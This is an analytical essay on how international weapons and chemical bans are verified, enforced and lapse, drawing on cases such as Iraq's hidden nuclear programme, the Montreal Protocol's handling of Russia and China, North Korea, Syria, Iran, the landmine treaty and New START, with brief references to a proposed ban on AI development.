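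The inspectors' basic method resembles an audit:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 88, 2 kilograms are missing. Cameras and seals help them check that nobody moves material between visits. Auditing works well at a small plant but less well at a large one, because measurements are never exact and the possible error grows with the amount of material. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kilograms without a clear discrepancy in its accounts. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so the missing material could make about ten.

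Iraq evaded inspection by building a second nuclear programme that it did not declare. After Israel bombed its largest reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the rare type that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Its main method used huge magnets to separate the two types of uranium. The United States had used this technique during the Second World War, but by the 1980s experts considered it obsolete and were not looking for it. IAEA inspectors visited the declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found all the fuel accounted for. They went only to the declared buildings, so they did not see the undeclared laboratories on the same site or the large enrichment plants elsewhere.

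The programme came to light because Iraq lost a war and the 1991 ceasefire allowed inspectors to go anywhere. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at a team photographing trucks loaded with the magnets. Despite this access, Coe and Vaynman say that Iraq went on hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

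The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that adopts it must declare every stage of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other buildings at a declared site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and test the dust for the microscopic particles that enrichment leaves, which are very hard to clean up. South Korea's protocol took effect in 2004, and within months the government admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000, a tiny violation compared with Iraq's.

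More than 140 countries now have an Additional Protocol in force, but it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it. It also works best when inspectors have some idea where to look. Wasil and colleagues recount that the IAEA inspected Iran's secret programme after an exile group revealed it in 2002. Inspectors did more of the detection themselves in North Korea, where their plutonium measurements contradicted the government's declaration in 1992.

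### Listening for explosions

The monitoring network of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the closest equivalent to the air sampling that exposed illegal CFC-11. Its sensors around the world detect ground vibrations, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Just over 300 of the 337 planned facilities are working, although the treaty has never entered into force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. An underground explosion shakes the ground in a different pattern from most earthquakes because it pushes outwards in every direction at once, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault.

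For a test in hard rock, a standard rule of thumb relates the strength of the signal to the size of the explosion:

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log<sub>10</sub>(yield in kilotons)

An explosion of one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, registers at about magnitude 4.5, and one of a tenth of a kiloton at about 3.7. The treaty's organisation says its network can detect tests of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In much of the northern hemisphere it can detect considerably smaller ones. The network was only partly built when it detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton.

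A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavern, where air absorbs much of the shock. When American scientists tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than normal. That lowers the magnitude by about 1.85, so a muffled one-kiloton test would register at only 2.6. Thousands of earthquakes and mining blasts are at least that strong every year. The country would still have to dig the cavern unnoticed and keep radioactive gas from leaking out.

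In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a small nuclear test in June 2020 and muffling the blast. China denied it. The head of the test-ban treaty's organisation said that its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test. But the network could have missed a test that was small and muffled enough, so its data could not settle the dispute. Inspectors might have helped, but they cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

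Even so, tests small enough to escape detection mainly help countries that already know how to design nuclear weapons. A country developing its first bomb would find it hard to keep the yield that low, or to predict it well enough to choose the right cavern.

### Why an honest country might refuse inspectors

Many countries refuse inspections even when they intend to comply. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model of two countries, one that might arm in secret and another that wants to be sure the first does not. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but the same access may show the inspecting country where the other is weak. A deal fails if the inspecting country needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow.

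A simplified version of their calculation shows how the required access depends on the technology. Suppose that a secret programme costs 1 to run for a year and has a 10% chance of success, and that success is worth 50. On average, a year of cheating gains 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. Suppose also that a country forfeits benefits worth 10 if anyone discovers the cheating, which happens if the programme succeeds and becomes known, or if it fails and inspectors detect it anyway. If their chance of detecting it is *d*, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

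(0.1 + 0.9 × *d*) × 10 ≥ 4

The inspectors therefore need at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the programme each year. For a country with better scientists, whose programme has a 20% chance of success, they need an 88% chance. If that country could safely give inspectors only enough access for a 60% chance of detection, no deal would be possible, even if it had no wish to cheat.

The main example is Iraq after the 1991 war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam's palaces and at the agency responsible for both hiding the weapons and guarding him. Saddam had good reason to fear inspections. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.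 They became convinced of a violation that did not exist, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They made no such agreement on armies and air forces, partly because inspections would have exposed weaknesses. Britain's navy minister feared they would reveal "the bareness of the cupboard" to its ally France. In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" missile inspections, then decided it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles succeeded after the Americans proposed inspecting a single factory, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

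The history of nuclear test bans also fits this theory, although the paper does not discuss it. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were then hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union feared spying and would accept no more than three.

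The weakness of the theory is that cheating governments give the same reasons for refusing inspections as honest ones. The Soviet Union, which was hiding a huge illegal germ weapons programme, and Iraq in the late 1990s, which had almost nothing to hide, both cited their security. Captured recordings of Saddam's private meetings support the theory in his case. Without such records, outsiders can't easily tell whether a government is protecting legitimate secrets or a banned weapon.

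### When forbidden work looks like permitted work

To find which technologies make this trade-off worst, Vaynman and Volpe sort military technologies by whether the forbidden use looks different from civilian ones and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when forbidden and permitted uses look alike, and that access reveals many more secrets when the technology is widely used.

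| | Forbidden use is easy to recognise | Forbidden use looks like permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles after 1970: treaties with several kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: treaties with limited inspections or none | Cyber weapons and recent drones: no treaty |

This explains why countries accepted nuclear inspections. Inspectors have to go inside a nuclear plant because it can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, but they learn little there about the host's tanks or aircraft. Military uses of cyber tools and drones are also hard to distinguish from civilian ones without close inspection, and that inspection would reveal more about the host's other military capabilities. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect AI to fall into it too.

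They examine 24 technologies, some in more than one period, which gives 29 cases. By their own assessment, 23 strongly support the theory and none contradicts it. That record is less impressive because only five cases are in the dead zone. One is the motor vehicle, which no government seriously tried to ban. Another is biological weapons since 1953, which are covered by a treaty. They count that treaty's lack of verification as moderate support for the theory. The theory is therefore better at predicting whether a treaty will have effective inspections than whether governments will sign one.

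It is harder to explain why the chemical weapons treaty got inspectors and the biological weapons treaty did not. Vaynman and Volpe give the two technologies the same ratings for the period since the 1950s. Both are hard to distinguish from peaceful work, have few military uses, and belong to large civilian industries. Yet Vaynman and Volpe place biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons among the technologies that governments can inspect, so the ratings alone can't explain the difference.

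A likely reason is the amount of material involved. An army preparing for chemical war needs thousands of tonnes of agents, plus storage depots and filled shells. Germs multiply, so a government can keep a small vial and grow a stockpile when it needs one. Inspectors who found no stockpile of germs would have learned little. Coe and Vaynman account for this more directly, since they expect smaller and faster-moving capabilities to require more intrusive inspections. It was also easier to win support for the chemical treaty because the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to destroy most of their stocks.

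The two theories also differ on why the superpowers failed to limit long-range missiles in 1964 but succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles became easier to recognise, because the Soviet Union moved them into underground silos while its space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. Both changes probably helped, because monitoring the missiles required both photographing their sites and telling them apart from space rockets.

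### What makes a violation visible

The violations that eventually came to light differ greatly in how long they lasted.

| Violation | Permitted activity it resembled | Hidden for about | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 production | Almost none, since the gas was banned | 5 years | Air samples |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Ordinary heavy industry | 9 years | A lost war |
| Soviet germ weapons | Vaccine and drug production | 14 years | A defector |
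| Soviet whaling | Legal whaling | 45 years | Soviet scientists |

The table omits undiscovered violations, so it may make detection look more reliable than it is. It suggests that size affects detection less than one might expect. Iraq's enrichment plants were enormous, and the Soviet germ programme was one of the largest secret weapons projects ever, but from outside both looked like ordinary industry. Large objects with no lawful counterpart, such as battleships, are easy to detect, but small quantities are hard to detect even when the substance is unmistakable, as with the nerve agent in Salisbury.

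A ban is also easier to monitor when fewer sites could be used to break it. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making nuclear material with a ban on assembling it into weapons. The material comes from a few large plants that work slowly, whereas a small team could assemble weapons quickly at any of dozens of military bases. Negotiators can therefore help inspectors by forbidding the step that requires the most conspicuous equipment, even if a different step is the dangerous one. Inspectors in Iraq, by contrast, were looking for small things that could have been in almost any building.

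Insiders can expose violations that are hard to see from outside, and a large programme needs more insiders. Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has a 1-in-100,000 chance of exposing it in any year. With 30,000 such people, the chance of exposure is about 26% a year and 98% over 14 years. With 300, it is about 4% over 14 years. This calculation assumes that insiders act independently, which real ones do not, and the odds also depend on what happens to people who talk. Thousands of Soviet whalers knew that their catch reports were false, but they lived in a police state with closed borders, and most had no way of reaching anyone who could use the information. Pasechnik defected during a business trip to Paris. The draft treaty to halt AI development, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on both whistleblowers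 and challenge inspections to help find hidden chips. Whistleblowers are likely to be least available in the countries where inspectors would need them most.

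## What happens to countries that break a ban

Detecting a violation does little good unless someone stops it, and the critic's third premise is that no one will. Specialists in international law have argued since the early 1990s about how to make states comply. The managerial school holds that most violators need help complying, while the enforcement school holds that any demanding treaty must be backed by a threat of punishment.

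### Help or punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* for helping countries that break a treaty. No government has to sign a treaty, and officials spend years bargaining over the text, so it usually fits their country's interests. Afterwards, a ministry finds it easier to follow the rule than to keep reconsidering it. Some governments cheat deliberately, but Chayes and Chayes think this is rare and offer three more common explanations for violations.

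One reason countries break a ban, or appear to, is unclear wording. The 1972 treaty on missile defence required each superpower to put its early-warning radars "along the periphery" of its territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably allowed. Another reason is that some governments lack the capacity to comply. Any government can stop testing bombs in the atmosphere by deciding to, but to end the use of a chemical it has to write regulations and make private firms obey them. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their CFC consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to do so. The last reason is that economies change slowly, so a country that is on course to comply can look like a violator in any given year.

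On this view, sanctions are usually the wrong tool. They are expensive and hard to organise, and a treaty can survive some cheating, much as a speed limit does when most drivers exceed it slightly. Even a clear breach may not need severe punishment. For example, the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States stayed in the treaty while it complained for years and linked the dispute to future arms control. Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

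A high rate of compliance may show only that most treaties ask for little, because governments avoid promises they would struggle to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* by comparing treaties to school orchestras. A school board member who wants to save money on rehearsals counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals, and in another that hasn't. She finds few in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. They therefore want to know a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

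A model of two countries with tariffs of 100% shows why the size of the agreed cuts matters. Both countries gain if both cut their tariffs, but each does better by keeping its own tariff while the other cuts. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The punishment for cheating is a return to high tariffs, and two rounds of it are enough to protect a deal to cut tariffs by 5%. A deal to cut them by 37% needs permanent punishment. Even that is too weak to protect deeper cuts, which would need some penalty from outside the deal.

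To deter a country, the penalty must exceed what it expects to gain from cheating, but does not have to match the harm done. If other countries catch only half of all violations, the penalty must be at least twice the gain from each one.

Both schools cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers as a success that supports their view. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and for decades captains ignored it. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep the oil and the ballast water apart, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that port officials could easily check. Downs and colleagues add that ports could detain any ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day. The change probably needed both, since ports had to be able to tell which ships had broken the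 rule in order to detain them.

The two camps partly agree. Chayes and Chayes report that Japan accepted a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. Downs and his co-authors concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement has. But a lack of capacity and unclear rules cannot explain every breach. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, a European treaty on air pollution, was clearly worded and gave governments enough time, yet countries with more capable governments complied no better than the rest.

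Downs and his co-authors count the Montreal Protocol among shallow treaties because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before it was ratified. That fairly describes what the 1987 text required of the United States, which had reason to cut anyway. It describes the later ban less well, especially for countries that still wanted to make the gases. How the treaty handled those countries is a better test of the dispute.

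### The ozone treaty's procedure

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out what happens when a member may have broken the rules. Another member can complain in writing, with evidence. The Secretariat can raise a problem it notices while preparing its reports. A country can also report itself, explaining why its best efforts have failed.

After a complaint, the Secretariat has two weeks to send it to the accused country, which normally has three months to reply. Within six months the case goes to the Implementation Committee, which consists of ten member countries elected for two years and usually meets twice a year. The committee tries to find out what went wrong and reach "an amicable solution". It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. The accused country can take part in the discussion but cannot help write the recommendations, which typically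 include a plan with a target for each year. The annual meeting of all the parties then makes the decision. A contested complaint can easily take a year to reach that meeting.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists what the parties may do when a country breaks the treaty. They can give it assistance, such as money, training or technology. They can also issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights and privileges under the treaty, including trade and access to funding. The list contains no fines, and a country that lost all its privileges would be in roughly the same position as one that had never joined.

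Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, explains why the procedure is so mild. Many developing countries had joined the treaty to escape its trade restrictions on non-members, without knowing how they would meet its demands, so they were wary of a strong procedure. By drawing these countries in, the trade restrictions made it harder to agree on punishments for members.

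Much of the committee's early work concerned missing data. In 1993 it invited nine countries to explain why they had not reported theirs. Six came, and five countries provided the figures at the meeting or shortly before. In 1994 the parties decided to withhold money from countries that failed to report their baseline data, the figures from which the treaty measures later cuts. Mauritania responded to that threat almost at once. Victor concludes that the committee's friendly approach worked better because it was backed by such threats. However, reporting data is far easier for a government than closing its factories.

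### How Russia stopped making CFCs

Industrial countries had to stop making and using CFCs by the start of 1996. The Soviet Union had ratified the ozone treaty, and Russia inherited both the obligation and a collapsing economy. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine announced that they might miss the deadline and planned to ask the full meeting of the parties for five more years. The Implementation Committee instead treated their request as five countries reporting themselves, and told Russia, Belarus and Ukraine to produce plans for complying with the existing rules.

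None of the three countries could easily refuse, because they needed foreign money. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund that would pay for much of the work, was waiting for the committee's approval. The committee judged the first plans inadequate and asked for more detail. Until then, Russia had not reported its full baseline data.

That December, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* made aid to Russia depend on settling any questions with the committee. It also allowed Russia to sell CFCs to other former Soviet states only if those states did not resell them. Russia had hoped to earn hard currency from exports and objected strongly, so the parties adopted the decision "by consensus" with one country dissenting. Victor notes that the decision may have been the treaty's first use of substantial trade sanctions, depending on how its ambiguous text is read.

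Russia then broke the ban openly. In 1996 it consumed 13,955 tonnes of banned substances, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, none of it for permitted uses. But its CFC consumption had fallen from 20,990 tonnes to 12,345 in a year. In 1998 the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* combined all three kinds of measure. Aid would continue, and the parties would treat Russia as a member in good standing as long as it met its commitments, including ending production by June 2000. The decision also cautioned that if Russia failed, the parties would consider suspending its privileges and cutting off trade in the gases.

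Donors meanwhile offered to pay for the factories to close. According to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*, ten countries promised $19 million, on top of $10 million from the GEF. The money was for seven enterprises that could make about 140,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances a year, as edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants* reports. That is about 20 cents per kilogram of annual capacity, which matches the GEF's figure for the project.

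Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, but the parties did not carry out their threat. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* records that Russia closed its CFC production on 20 December 2000. The companies received their money only after inspectors confirmed the closures, and the World Bank arranged to monitor the sites for five years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. Data for 2001 confirmed that production and consumption had ended, and the parties commended Russia for its efforts in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35*.

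Russia, a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the Security Council, broke a worldwide ban for five years and then stopped. The managerial school can point to the patience and the money, and the enforcement school to the export restrictions and the conditions on every payment. I would not give either all the credit, because Russia also had unusually little to lose. In 1996 it made 16,770 tonnes of the main CFCs, roughly an eighth of what the seven enterprises could produce. The government was being asked to give up half-idle factories whose product had fewer legal buyers every year.

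Paying violators may also encourage other countries to break the rules in the hope of a similar offer. The ozone treaty limited this risk because it already paid developing countries to comply, so they had little to gain by cheating first.

### Smugglers and secret factories

Governments that wanted to obey the ban still had to enforce it on their own citizens. In the mid-1990s the United States taxed CFCs heavily and had millions of cars whose air conditioners needed them. Smugglers brought in cheap CFCs from Russia and elsewhere. Some labelled new CFCs as recycled CFCs, which were still legal to import. Others declared shipments as bound for Latin America and then sold them in the United States. Estimates of the illegal trade worldwide ran to about 20,000 tonnes a year.

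The treaty's own procedure did little to stop smuggling. According to Victor, the Implementation Committee had not addressed the problem by the end of 1995, although campaigners had taken it up. American customs officers and prosecutors did most of the early enforcement, and courts sent some smugglers to prison. In 1997 the parties agreed that members must license imports and exports, which lets officials compare one country's records with another's. The illegal trade shrank as old equipment wore out and legal production ended in developing countries. Customs officers were therefore helped by falling demand for CFCs, while police fighting the drug trade have never had such help from falling demand.

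In 2018, air samples revealed that factories in China's eastern provinces were making CFC-11. Other governments had paid to end this production through the Multilateral Fund, which agreed in 1999 to give China $150 million to close its CFC plants.

Chinese officials inspected foam makers across the country, demolished illegal plants and tightened supervision of factories that make carbon tetrachloride, the main ingredient of CFC-11. China also began building its own network to monitor such gases. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province fined a foam company 700,000 yuan, about $100,000, for using CFC-11 and sentenced its manager to ten months in prison.

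The parties as a group did much less. At their meetings in 2018 and 2019, they asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate, urged members to report any illegal production, and discussed how to improve monitoring. No government filed a formal complaint against China, and the parties did not caution it or suspend its privileges, so the only penalties were those China itself imposed on people.

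Emissions from eastern China returned to their earlier level by 2019, a good result without sanctions, though the decline may have begun before the discovery became public. It helped that the Chinese government wanted the production to end, since the cheap foam benefited the builders who bought it but did almost nothing for the state. If the government had protected the factories, the other parties would have had poor options. Cutting off the Fund's money would have slowed China's work on other ozone-depleting gases, and a trade ban would have hit the world's largest supplier of their replacements.

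### North Korea

Countries find it harder to give up weapons than the chemicals used to make foam. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. Chayes and Chayes cite this as a case where pressure worked, but their article appeared in the spring of 1993, just as North Korea's compliance was breaking down. Inspectors had found that its plutonium did not match its declaration, and they demanded access to two more sites. In March, North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the treaty.

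The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in 1994. But Seoul, the South Korean capital, is within range of North Korean artillery, and a war would probably have been devastating. So the United States made a deal with North Korea instead. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors, which were expected to cost more than $4 billion.

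The freeze held for eight years. Then, in 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal was complete, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

The Security Council imposed sanctions after that test and tightened them repeatedly. By the end of 2017 the sanctions banned North Korea's main exports, including coal and textiles, and capped its oil imports. China accounted for most of North Korea's trade and was never willing to apply enough pressure to risk the government's collapse. In 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests and is thought to have several dozen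 warheads. The sanctions have made it poorer and probably slowed its weapons programmes, but they have not made it give up any of its nuclear weapons.

### Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, though it had accepted the 1925 ban on using poison gas in war. The United States blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad and prepared to attack. Russia, Assad's ally, then negotiated a deal with the United States under which Syria would join the convention and surrender its chemical weapons.

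Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and by the end of June 2014 it had shipped all of it out of the country, in the middle of a civil war. Few disarmament efforts have removed so much so fast. Syria seems to have complied because it faced a credible threat of force and an ally had promised to protect Assad if he cooperated.

But the Syrian government had not declared all its chemical weapons. Its forces dropped chlorine from helicopters, and in April 2017 they used sarin again, killing about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. International investigators held the government responsible, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase, and a year later it attacked again with Britain and France after a chlorine attack. In 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's right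 to vote, the first time they had done this to any country.

None of these measures produced a complete declaration. Inspectors gained real cooperation only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government promised to help find what was left. The earlier deal still mattered, because a government that had kept all 1,300 tonnes could have killed far more people.

### Iran

Iran enriched uranium in secret until an exile group exposed it in 2002. The Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006, but Iran kept adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The pressure increased sharply in 2012, when Europe stopped buying Iranian oil and American penalties deterred other customers, and Iran's oil exports fell by more than half.

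Under a 2015 agreement, Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges in exchange for relief from sanctions. By American estimates, the time it would need to make enough material for a bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. A country has little reason to trust a new offer if it lost the promised reward while it was still complying with the last one.

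The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms of this uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten. On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites.

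The strikes destroyed much of the equipment, but Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. European governments restored the UN sanctions in September, using a clause in the 2015 agreement that no veto could block. When the United States and Israel began a second, larger air campaign on 28 February 2026, the inspectors still could not say where the uranium was. The earlier strikes had set the programme back by an unknown amount and had left the outside world without its best source of information about what remained.

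### Why some breaches ended

Five cases cannot prove a rule, but they differ in ways that help explain the outcomes.

| Breach | What it was worth to the government | Who broke the rule | What outsiders could offer or threaten | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian CFCs | Some export income | Known factories | Money, export limits | Ended after five years |
| Chinese CFC-11 | Almost nothing | Firms hiding from the state | Mainly publicity | Largely ended |
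| Syrian chemical weapons | Help in a war for survival | The army | Air strikes | Partly ended |
| Iranian enrichment | The option of a bomb | The state | Sanctions relief, air strikes | Limited for a few years, then resumed |
| North Korean bomb | Protection from attack | The state | Aid, sanctions | Continued |

The value of the banned technology to the government seems to matter most. Donors paid $29 million to close the Russian factories. The reactors promised to North Korea would have cost over a hundred times as much, and the offer still did not end its nuclear weapons program. No plausible payment would persuade a ruler to give up something he believes is keeping him alive. Recent events have probably strengthened that belief, since the United States has bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but not North Korea, which has them. The critic's third premise is therefore wrong about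 violations that bring a government only money, but close to right about those it thinks it needs to survive.

Enforcement also depends on whether the government itself is the violator. China could send inspectors into a factory without anyone's permission and jail the people who ran it, but nobody could do that to the Syrian army. A ban is therefore easier to enforce when the likely violators are private companies, provided their government supports the ban and can control them. If a government only pretends to support it, outsiders may take years to notice.

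A violator's military strength matters less than its dependence on those who want it to stop. Russia in the 1990s had thousands of nuclear warheads, but it needed foreign money. Chayes and Chayes recall that in the 1970s American pressure ended projects in South Korea and Taiwan that could have produced plutonium. Both relied on the United States for their defence. North Korea and Syria relied instead on China and Russia, each of which could veto action in the Security Council. If China or Russia broke a ban on something it valued highly, other countries would have no patron to persuade and might have no safe way to use force.

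What a penalty can achieve depends on when it comes. Russia's extra CFCs did some damage each year, so stopping them late still prevented a good deal of harm. But a state that has tested a nuclear bomb can deter the attack that might have stopped it, and other countries must then use sanctions to get it to give up a weapon it already has. Countries have rarely given up nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, but it did so by choice, as the threats it had built them against receded. In North Korea, enforcers had 14 years of warning between the first suspicious measurements and the first test. They spent those years on a bargain that both sides came to distrust, and every military option looked worse than waiting.

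## How bans lapse or lose members

The critic's fourth premise is that every ban eventually decays. A ban can fail even if nobody cheats, because its members may leave, let it expire, or find that it no longer covers the weapons that matter. It can also collapse openly in a war.

### Landmines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. It lost no members until five countries that border Russia gave notice in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

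These countries did not leave the treaty to hide violations. In the notice published by the United Nations as *Latvia* (2025), the Latvian government said it had destroyed its last mines by 2010 and was leaving because Russia had invaded Ukraine and no other weapon could fully replace mines. Russia had never joined the treaty, and Poland told the other members that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided."

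Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country that is at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound by the treaty until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step that Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls unlawful. Campaigners who monitor the ban say Ukraine is now making and using mines, including some that it 3D-prints or drops from drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The wartime clause made this use a breach of the treaty but did not prevent it.

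The five countries that left the treaty made up about 3% of its membership at the start of 2025, and it still has 162 members, including three that joined recently. The percentage understates the loss, because those that left include several of the countries with the strongest reasons to want mines. Most members face no threat of invasion and give up little by staying.

The countries leaving the landmine treaty will take longer to rearm than they took to leave. Poland wants almost 15 million mines. Zaghloul (2026) reports in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* that Finland plans to buy a million for €100 million, with production starting in 2028. Finland will get its first new mines at least two and a half years after giving notice. The treaty's exit clause accounts for six months of that wait, and most of the rest is because Finland destroyed its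 old stock and has to restart production. A country leaving an AI ban would not face a similar delay if the ban had left large data centres running on permitted work.

### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It capped these weapons rather than banning them, but it shows how a treaty can end without either country withdrawing. It had a ten-year term, which the two governments could extend once by up to five years. They extended it in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

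The treaty was already weak by then. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both sides said they were still keeping to its numerical limits. President Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did too, but President Trump ignored the offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. An American official quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate".

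China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, and China says those two should make deep cuts first. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday". Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no limits, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

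A treaty with a fixed term expires unless its members renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so a dispute among them is no longer enough to end it.

### Poison gas in 1915

The 1899 declaration against gas collapsed during a war between its members. It covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gas, and Germany exploited that wording. In October 1914 its gunners fired shells that contained both an irritant and shrapnel, so spreading gas was not the shells' only purpose. German troops later released gas from cylinders, which German officials could argue were not projectiles. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, they opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the Allied trenches.

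Britain condemned the attack, then released chlorine from cylinders itself that September. Both sides were soon firing gas-filled shells, which the declaration clearly banned. The declaration ceased to apply once a non-member joined the war, so the formal obligation lapsed when the United States entered in 1917. Members could leave with a year's notice, but Germany had not done so.

Better monitoring would not have saved this ban, since everyone at the front could see the gas. Each army had held back partly because its enemy did, and that reason disappeared at Ypres. Yet governments revived the prohibition with a broader ban in 1925. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe kept large stocks of gas but did not use them against one another on the battlefield, largely because they feared retaliation.

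### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely halted the battleship race for 14 years. It let the United States and Britain keep 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. But it limited only the size of cruisers and their guns, not the number of cruisers, so navies built cruisers up to the limit of 10,000 tons.

A conference in 1927 failed to close this gap. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to cap their cruisers and destroyers but exempted most ships of 600 tons or less. Japan then tried to put much of a destroyer's armament on torpedo boats of about that size, and one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934.

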